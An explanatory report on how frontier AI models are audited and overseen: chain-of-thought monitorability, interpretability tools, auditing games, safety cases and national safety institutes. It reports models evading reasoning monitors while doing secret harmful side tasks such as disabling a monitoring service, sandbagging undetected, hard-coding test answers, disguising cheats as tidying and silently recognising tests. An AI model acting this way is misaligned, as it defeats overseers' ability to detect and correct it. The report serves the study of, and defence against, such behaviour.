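Some of the gap remained even then. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but it gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more often wrote plainly that it was getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

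Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only partly reassuring. On some health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more openly than Sol's. But in a test that gave both models a secret task, Astra tried to hide its actions as much as Sol did and was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding them.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The test measures ability, and a model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. But it is much safer to rely on the chain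 of thought for monitoring if the model can't disguise it.

The cause isn't clear. Astra's control over its reasoning and its ability to solve problems without writing anything down both grew during reward-based training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, but indirect pressure remains possible. It is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture weren't responsible.

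That last point matters because Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, in which the network passes its internal activity through the same layers several times. This lets the model do more work before it writes each word. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

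To see how much this matters in practice, OpenAI gave its models an ordinary coding task and told them to secretly carry out a harmful one as well, such as disabling a monitoring service. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the models' reasoning. A monitor built for the test that also saw their actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. When told to, Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without alerting a monitor designed to catch this.

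OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which it finds somewhat reassuring. If Astra can't do this, it can conceal only misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the claim unjustified. Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one, and even if OpenAI is right, the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning is growing. Another post, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring very probably won't be able to do its present job a year from now.

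That may prove too pessimistic, because OpenAI is trying to reverse the trend and monitors can still read actions. But OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if the next generations of models decline in the same way. It has promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

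### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is the main candidate for checking alignment from the inside. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. These numbers must contain whatever the model has computed so far, including things it never writes, but they are difficult to interpret.

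A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one thing. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, say honest and deceptive answers, and train the probe to tell them apart. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

The h's are the activation's numbers, and the w's (the weights) and b are the values the probe learned. If the activation had just two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and b equal to −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 82%. Probes need so little compute that they can run on everything a model does. But a probe learns whatever separates its examples, so if most of the deceptive ones happened to be about money, it may detect money rather than deception.

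Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder when they don't know what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + …, with nearly all the a's equal to zero

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it, for example "criticism of government". The method needs no labeled data, but the names are interpretations that can be wrong, and the dictionary may be missing an important concept.

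Steering means changing a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. To make a model more honest, for example, researchers can subtract the average activation for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones, then add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. If changing that information changes the model's behaviour, the model probably uses it.

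*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. Before starting the second line, it had apparently planned to end on "rabbit". When the researchers replaced that plan with one about a mouse, the line ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. Some of the other results made little sense, so the researchers had found part of the plan but could not fully control it.

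### A fault traced before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic also used their method in the real pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language for no obvious reason.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary English. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which gives the writer a reason to include whatever the activation contains. The researchers measure success as

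1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

so that always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, which means the descriptions lost a fair amount.

For a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user's first language as Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word "vodka" in the question to "champagne", so that word alone didn't explain the reply. In Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish cases too, the language appeared in the descriptions well before the model started writing in it. This led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the replies in the original language.

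This success is convincing because it led to a cause that people could check without trusting the method. However, the auditors already knew about the fault from the model's behaviour. The descriptions helped explain it, which is easier than discovering a fault nobody has noticed.

The descriptions also revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but the researchers showed that signs of it were more common in test records than in real use, and rarer when the test was more realistic. That is reasonable evidence, and it addresses a weakness of counting only the suspicions a model writes down.

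The main danger is that the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can use the descriptions as leads, but should be slow to accuse a model based on only one.

### Words a model is ready to use

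In July 2026 another team with access to Anthropic's models published a different way of reading them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the words a model is ready to use at a given moment, whether or not it then uses them.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change to an activation would affect what the model writes later. For each layer, it calculates

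J = average of (resulting change in the final layer / small change in this layer)

over a thousand samples of text. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one text and leaves the general tendency to produce certain words. Applied to a new activation, the lens produces a ranked list of them. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which the model never wrote.

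Gurnee and colleagues found that these representations help a model reason as well as prepare what it says. When these are suppressed, a model can still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. They compare this with a neuroscience theory that conscious thoughts occupy a small shared workspace, but take no position on whether models experience anything.

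During an alignment evaluation, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations behind these words, some models showed malicious tendencies that had been hidden before. This is the most important result for auditors, and it is close to the experiment that behavioural testers have needed. Removing part of a model's activity could also simply disrupt its behaviour, so auditors should compare the effect with that of removing the representations behind unrelated words.

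The lens also worked on models with planted faults. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that match a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. They also accept, as the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out, that well-practised misbehaviour may bypass the workspace entirely. This could be a serious gap, because an agent that has been rewarded for cheating thousands of times in training may no longer need to think about it. The digest also reports that outside researchers repeated the main findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so the results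 don't depend only on Anthropic's models.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a fault in a model so they can tell whether an audit missed it, whereas nobody knows how many faults an audit of an ordinary model missed.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to exploit errors in the system scoring its answers, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model questions. This result supports giving inspectors access to more than a model's answers, but with only four teams, skill or luck could explain the difference.

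People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its data and examining its activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to stick to an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were crucial to finding the objective.

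More attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the company would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe. The researchers had also used this game while developing their agents, so the published rates may be too favourable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave their written descriptions of activations to agents working on a task based on the same model. These agents found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. That would help outside inspectors, who may get access to activations more easily than to a company's data.

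### AISI's game on deliberate underperformance

A model could mislead a government about how dangerous it is by deliberately doing badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three did not but had odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of about the same size had to tell them apart. In a practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected.

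The main game was much harder. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to use transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. It then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. The training exposed the missed sandbagger, but the team still got three of the five models wrong, the same score it would have got by flagging all five without examining them.

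The probes did better than any method based on behaviour alone. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also reacted to unusual behaviour in models that were not sandbagging. The team found it hard to know when to trust them.

Training was the most useful method overall. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, since training the model and testing it again gives a better estimate either way. But there is still no reliable way to tell whether the model is deceptive.

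The AI Security Institute points out that companies don't always let outside testers train their models. Perfect examples are also difficult to write for open-ended tasks, such as long research projects. Taylor and colleagues add that one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round, are too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

AuditBench, released in February 2026, uses many games instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on examples of it or on documents describing it, and combined each way with two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

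The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour, which is more generous than a real audit could be. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the model's activations? | Success rate |
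|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with another model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. Steering models towards honesty worsened the agent's results, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. With one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

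Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have done better, so the results don't show that interpretability is of little use. They suggest that a government would need to pay for skilled auditors as well as tools.

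The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its methods only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well they work.

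People also find this work difficult. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested machine-learning researchers on complete records of AI experiments. The researchers knew that half the experiments contained deliberate sabotage, but they struggled to find it even with about 90 minutes per record, an AI-written audit report and an AI assistant. An auditor at a company would have a harder job in one respect, because they wouldn't know how often to expect sabotage.

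### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

All these success rates are for finding faults that researchers planted, which may be easier or harder to detect than faults that arise by accident.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model further on one narrow subject, and earlier work found that such training leaves traces in a model's activations that are fairly simple to read. A tendency that developed gradually over months of training on thousands of tasks could be spread much more widely. Players in a game also know there is a fault to find, and they can stop when they find it.

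AISI's red team deliberately trained its models to fool auditors. This is a fair test if the concern is a dishonest developer, but it may be too severe for a fault that nobody intended. A model that underperformed without being deliberately trained to might have to reason about when to do so, and a monitor could catch this in its chain of thought. The red team's models had no need for such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues accept that a real sandbagger could therefore be easier to detect, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

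The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies with the fault. Neither AuditBench's 58% nor the one in five from AISI's game is a reliable estimate of the chance that an audit will find a dangerous tendency in the next frontier model. The games are more useful for comparing methods, but even those comparisons are uncertain when the ranking changes with how researchers planted the fault.

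An institute's auditors could also test their methods on faults that arose in real training runs, if companies kept the affected model versions and shared them. Anthropic has early versions of Opus 4.6 that switched languages without being asked, and OpenAI has records of a training run in which agents increasingly probed the systems around them. These examples would include only faults that someone had already noticed, so auditors would still need planted faults to practise finding those meant to stay hidden.

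## When evidence justifies calling a model safe

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to use takes more than test results. A tester may report that a model did nothing harmful in 1,000 runs. Whether that is good enough depends on how often people will use the model, how bad a failure would be, and whether the tests were a fair sample of the work the model will do.

### What a clean record proves

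A tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p. Turned round, the same rule gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The runs can't show whether the true rate is far lower, or even zero.

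AISI ran its July 2026 cyber test 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Even if all 122 runs had finished without unsanctioned actions, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%. The table shows how this upper bound falls with more testing, and what it would mean for a service that handles 100 million tasks a day.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day |
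|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% | 2.5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Ten thousand failures a day might be tolerable if each one is a badly formatted file, but not if each one is a deleted customer database. Few testers could afford to run a long agent task 300 million times, but the service would handle that many tasks in three days. A company is therefore likely to discover its model's rarest failures after release, which is a good reason to keep monitoring the model.

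A single failure in 30,000 runs also raises the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester would then need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000.

### Why the true rate may be higher

The calculation treats the runs as independent. If the 30,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the tester has closer to 300 independent results, and the bound is about 1%.

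It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If 1% of customers' tasks are of a kind the testers never tried, a service with 100 million tasks a day would handle a million of these without direct evidence about them, and repeating the old tests wouldn't provide any.

The other big assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If it recognises 99% of the 30,000 runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The bound is again about 1%, a hundred times higher than it seemed.

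Pistillo and Stix (2025), of Apollo Research, concluded in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that no existing evaluation can guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended. The paper advises American defence and intelligence agencies. It compares alignment testing to a background check, which can turn up reasons to distrust someone but can't prove that the person is trustworthy.

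They advise writing down the expected results before testing and comparing the actual results with them afterwards. This makes it harder for an agency that badly wants a model to explain away a poor result. They also recommend starting with unclassified, low-stakes work and few permissions, gradually adding more, and returning the model to controlled testing if it does anything worrying.

### A safety case for one agent

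A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted it. A safety case improves on a list of test results because its author has to explain why the results support the conclusion, so a critic can see where the reasoning might fail.

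A company that finishes a coding agent in January and uses it for internal research might claim that, over the next three months, the agent will sabotage fewer than 1 in 8,000 of its research tasks. The following case for that claim is invented but fairly realistic.

| Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The grading model would find fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs sabotaged | It found none in 30,000 runs | The runs may repeat too few scenarios |
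| The grading model catches at least 80% of sabotage | It caught that share of the sabotage that staff had planted | Real sabotage may be subtler |
| The agent behaves in real work as it does in tests (weakest step) | The tests use past tasks, and the agent rarely mentions being tested | It may recognise tests silently |
| The agent won't change during the three months | Staff must approve any new training, tools or permissions | A small update may matter more than staff expect |

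The figure of 1 in 8,000 comes from the first two rows. If the grader misses a fifth of all sabotage, the true rate could be higher than the rate it finds, and 1/10,000 divided by 0.8 is 1/8,000.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that each step is wrong at 5%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The chance that at least one step is wrong is then between 40% and 65%, depending on how often the errors occur together. Another 100,000 test runs would reduce only the 5%. The company would do better to spend its money on the weakest step, perhaps by rerunning the tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested.

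Even if the company made a sound case for this claim, it would still have to explain why sabotage in 1 in 8,000 tasks is acceptable. That depends on what the agent can damage and how quickly staff would notice.

### AISI's sketches

AISI began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published several partial examples, which they call sketches. The sketches show what a full safety case would need, including evidence that nobody has yet.

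One sketch is based on the claim that a model can't do serious harm in cyberspace because it lacks the ability. This is the easiest kind of case to make, since testers can measure ability fairly directly, but it no longer holds once a model becomes capable of such harm. After Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network, a developer could hardly rely on inability alone.

Another sketch relies on control and assumes the model might be hostile. It concerns an agent that could smuggle sensitive data out of a company. A red team designs models to steal the data, runs them against the company's safeguards in a simulation of the real setting, and measures how often they succeed. The developer must then argue that the red team's models were at least as good at stealing data as the real one would be, and that the safeguards will work as well in practice as they did in the test.

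Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI published a sketch in 2025 of an argument that a model is aligned even though it is capable of doing harm. Their example is an agent that might sabotage an AI company's research by producing false results, including results too complicated for people to check unaided. The developer trains the agent through debate. Two copies of the model argue about an answer, a judge decides which copy made the better case, and training rewards the winner. A copy that lies risks losing, because its opponent earns a reward for exposing the lie.

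The argument needs four claims to hold:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will stay mostly honest in use, with training continuing after deployment.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The step from skill to honesty is probably the weakest. A dishonest debater may build a long argument containing a flaw that its opponent can't find, and the judge will then reward the lie. The agent may also hold back during training and never try the answers that training was supposed to improve. Buhl and colleagues treat these as open research problems, so their sketch is a plan for a safety case and doesn't yet justify calling any model safe.

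The fourth claim limits where the argument could apply. An occasional false answer may do little damage when an agent summarises hundreds of experiments and no decision depends on a single summary, but it could do a great deal of damage if the agent controls the only backup.

### What safety engineers object to

Some specialists in conventional safety engineering think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that AI safety cases begin too late. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until the system leaves service. AI researchers have concentrated on whether a finished model is ready to deploy.

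They compare AI to aircraft. Passengers can trust a plane mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and only in small part because it didn't crash in tests. A similar case for trusting an AI model would cover decisions such as whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In the cyber sketch, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The system's failure on tests doesn't establish that claim unless someone explains why the tests cover the important ways to attack. They also reject a suggestion from work on AI safety cases that organisational culture matters mainly for less capable systems. They think a powerful and opaque system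 needs a careful organisation even more.

The complaint about timing is convincing. At OpenAI, the earliest warning of the Hugging Face attack came from a training run two months before it, and a safety case based only on tests of the finished model could have missed that warning. But other industries have an advantage that AI developers can't easily copy. Aircraft engineers know a good deal about how metal and engines fail, while nobody can yet trace most of a model's behaviour to particular design decisions. Starting earlier would add useful evidence, but it wouldn't give AI developers that kind of understanding.

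Safety cases can also fail badly where the method is well established. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see a similar concern in criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. A government that requires safety cases will therefore need reviewers who are able and willing to reject one.

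### OpenAI's proposals

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before major training runs could continue. This would partly address the engineers' objection, because a developer would have to make its argument during development, while the model was still easy to change.

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a related rule that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That is a sensible place to start, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

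The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

where "typical" means the geometric mean. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Developers can calculate this cheaply during training, before anyone has built a full set of tests.

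However, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. A limit based mainly on perplexity would have much the same weakness as one based on computing power. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other evaluations.

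Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. This is a serious omission, since a company that judges its own safety case has a reason to accept it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they also argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, a safety case for such a system would need to show more than alignment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the same day that the American government should have the power to halt development of models that are too powerful to contain easily.

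### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers have used mathematics to look for a limit on what any alignment check could achieve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Never takes a harmful action" is such a property, if someone can define harm exactly.

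No checking program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever take a harmful action. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed box, where it can do no harm, and takes a harmful action if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the checker would also reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P.

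In 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that alignment is undecidable in general, which means no single method can give the right answer for every possible program. Some programs can still be checked. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is plainly harmless. A checker may also answer "don't know" in difficult cases, which a cautious company could treat as a no. Engineers can also design systems to be easier to check, for example by guaranteeing that they stop, as Melo and colleagues recommended.

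The undecidability theorem doesn't apply in the same way to a language model with fixed limits on input and output length, because a tester could in principle try every input. In practice, testers can try only a tiny fraction, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The practical obstacles to proving a frontier model safe are its size and the difficulty of defining harm. Undecidability is a good reason not to fund a search for a universal alignment test, but it doesn't justify ending checks on particular models.

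### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

AISI judges that today's evidence doesn't support confidence in much more capable systems. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, explain this in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The government published the four-page letter on 30 November, after Burnham asked AISI to make it public.

The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Their main conclusion, which they said they held with great uncertainty, was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both passages.

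In safety-case terms, AISI was saying that nobody can yet support the step from "these methods work on today's models" to "they will work on much stronger ones". It was not predicting that current techniques will fail. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* had already described existing control methods as "likely to be insufficient" for more capable systems. The letter added an argument about how little time there may be to improve them.

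That argument concerns AI companies' use of their own models to build the next ones. If models eventually did all of this work without people, each system would develop a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Inc. Russia (2026) describes AISI's evidence in detail, which includes three years of AISI's own research and data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. AISI thought automated research could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027.

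At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research work involved AI substantially, but Anthropic had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

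This is why AISI also worries about partial automation. If models produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models for some of the checking, and a mistake those checks miss could affect later generations of models. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, warns that faster progress could outpace work on measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and developing and testing safeguards. A safety case that takes three months to prepare would then be less useful by the time it was finished.

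Governments may also learn about the problem late. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after it had begun.

AISI acknowledged that it doesn't know when progress will accelerate or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it down, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, which is a large part of research. Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates. The OpenAI figure measures how much work agents do, not how good it is, so progress may increase by much less than the sixfold or even twelvefold increase in agents' work.

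The statement about safety techniques depends less on these forecasts, because developers would need evidence that their methods work on the next model even if progress slowed. The results from Astra and from auditing games give reasons for doubt. According to Inc. Russia, AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering frontier model monitoring, transparency about automated research, and risk management.

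## What a national AI safety institute is and what it may do

AISI can warn the Prime Minister about advanced AI, but it can't order a company to hand over a model, correct a fault or delay a release. Most of the institutes other governments have set up since 2023 also lack these powers. How much they can do depends on what companies agree to show them and on who in government directs their work.

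### Institutes, regulators, auditors and safety teams

IAPS considers safety evaluations central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and divides that work into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes inventing better tests, such as AISI's auditing game on deliberate underperformance by models. Work on standards turns those methods into guidance for companies and other testers. Cooperation covers running joint tests with other countries and sharing findings between companies and ministers.

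Other organisations do some of the same work, but an institute differs in who employs its testers, how they get access to a model and what they can do about a bad result.

| Body | Who usually chooses and pays for it | Access to models | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | The developer | The fullest, from the start of training | Advise managers, who may overrule it |
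| Private auditor | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Withhold or qualify its approval |
| Safety institute | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to | Tell the developer and ministers, and sometimes the public |
| Regulator | The government | Whatever the law requires | Order changes, impose fines or stop sales |

*Guardrails for Growth*, a 2026 report by a committee of British MPs, distinguished the role of an institute from that of a regulator. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

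An institute differs from a private auditor mainly in its independence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that, under the accord leading American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. A state tester doesn't need the developer's fees, and Mint's *AI oversight* lists this freedom from commercial conflicts among AISI's main advantages. AISI adds that state evaluators can draw on national security information and expertise. For example, a tester who knows how hostile states attack power networks can probably design a more realistic test.

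But governments have their own interests, and a minister may want to attract AI companies or avoid a quarrel with an ally. IAPS also records complaints that the institutes' close relations with industry could make them less impartial, that they neglect subjects such as bias and national competitiveness, and that they may duplicate the work of standards bodies.

The public seems to expect more of AI safety institutes than they can deliver without regulatory powers. The British government published a survey of nine countries in October 2023, just before its own institute opened. In seven of them, an AI safety institute was the most popular choice to take overall responsibility for making AI safe, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

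### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office evaluates models, helps write standards and works with institutes abroad. It is also part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it is best described as a regulator that also does the work of an institute.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet its demands. Under the Act, the Office can start by requiring documents and other information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

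A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act provides for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Source code alone would be of little use, so the value of this power will depend on whether the Commission also insists on access to, for example, internal computations or training records.

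The powers are also limited to models that a developer puts on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally, or sells only to Americans, may fall outside them. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AISI has no legal powers, but it has often tested models before they went on sale anywhere.

The Commission's early response to the summer's security incidents was cooperative. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, and work with partners such as Canada and Britain on evaluating models. An invitation doesn't show whether an unwilling company would open a model to the Office. The fining power was then about six weeks old, and a serious investigation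 would take longer.

### Bodies that coordinate or fund research

Other governments give the same or a similar name to quite different bodies. Japan's institute is part of a government information technology agency and mostly produces light-touch guidance on testing. South Korea's belongs to a state electronics research laboratory, and Singapore's grew out of a university research centre. ITPro's *Reports* notes that Australia has followed Britain's voluntary model.

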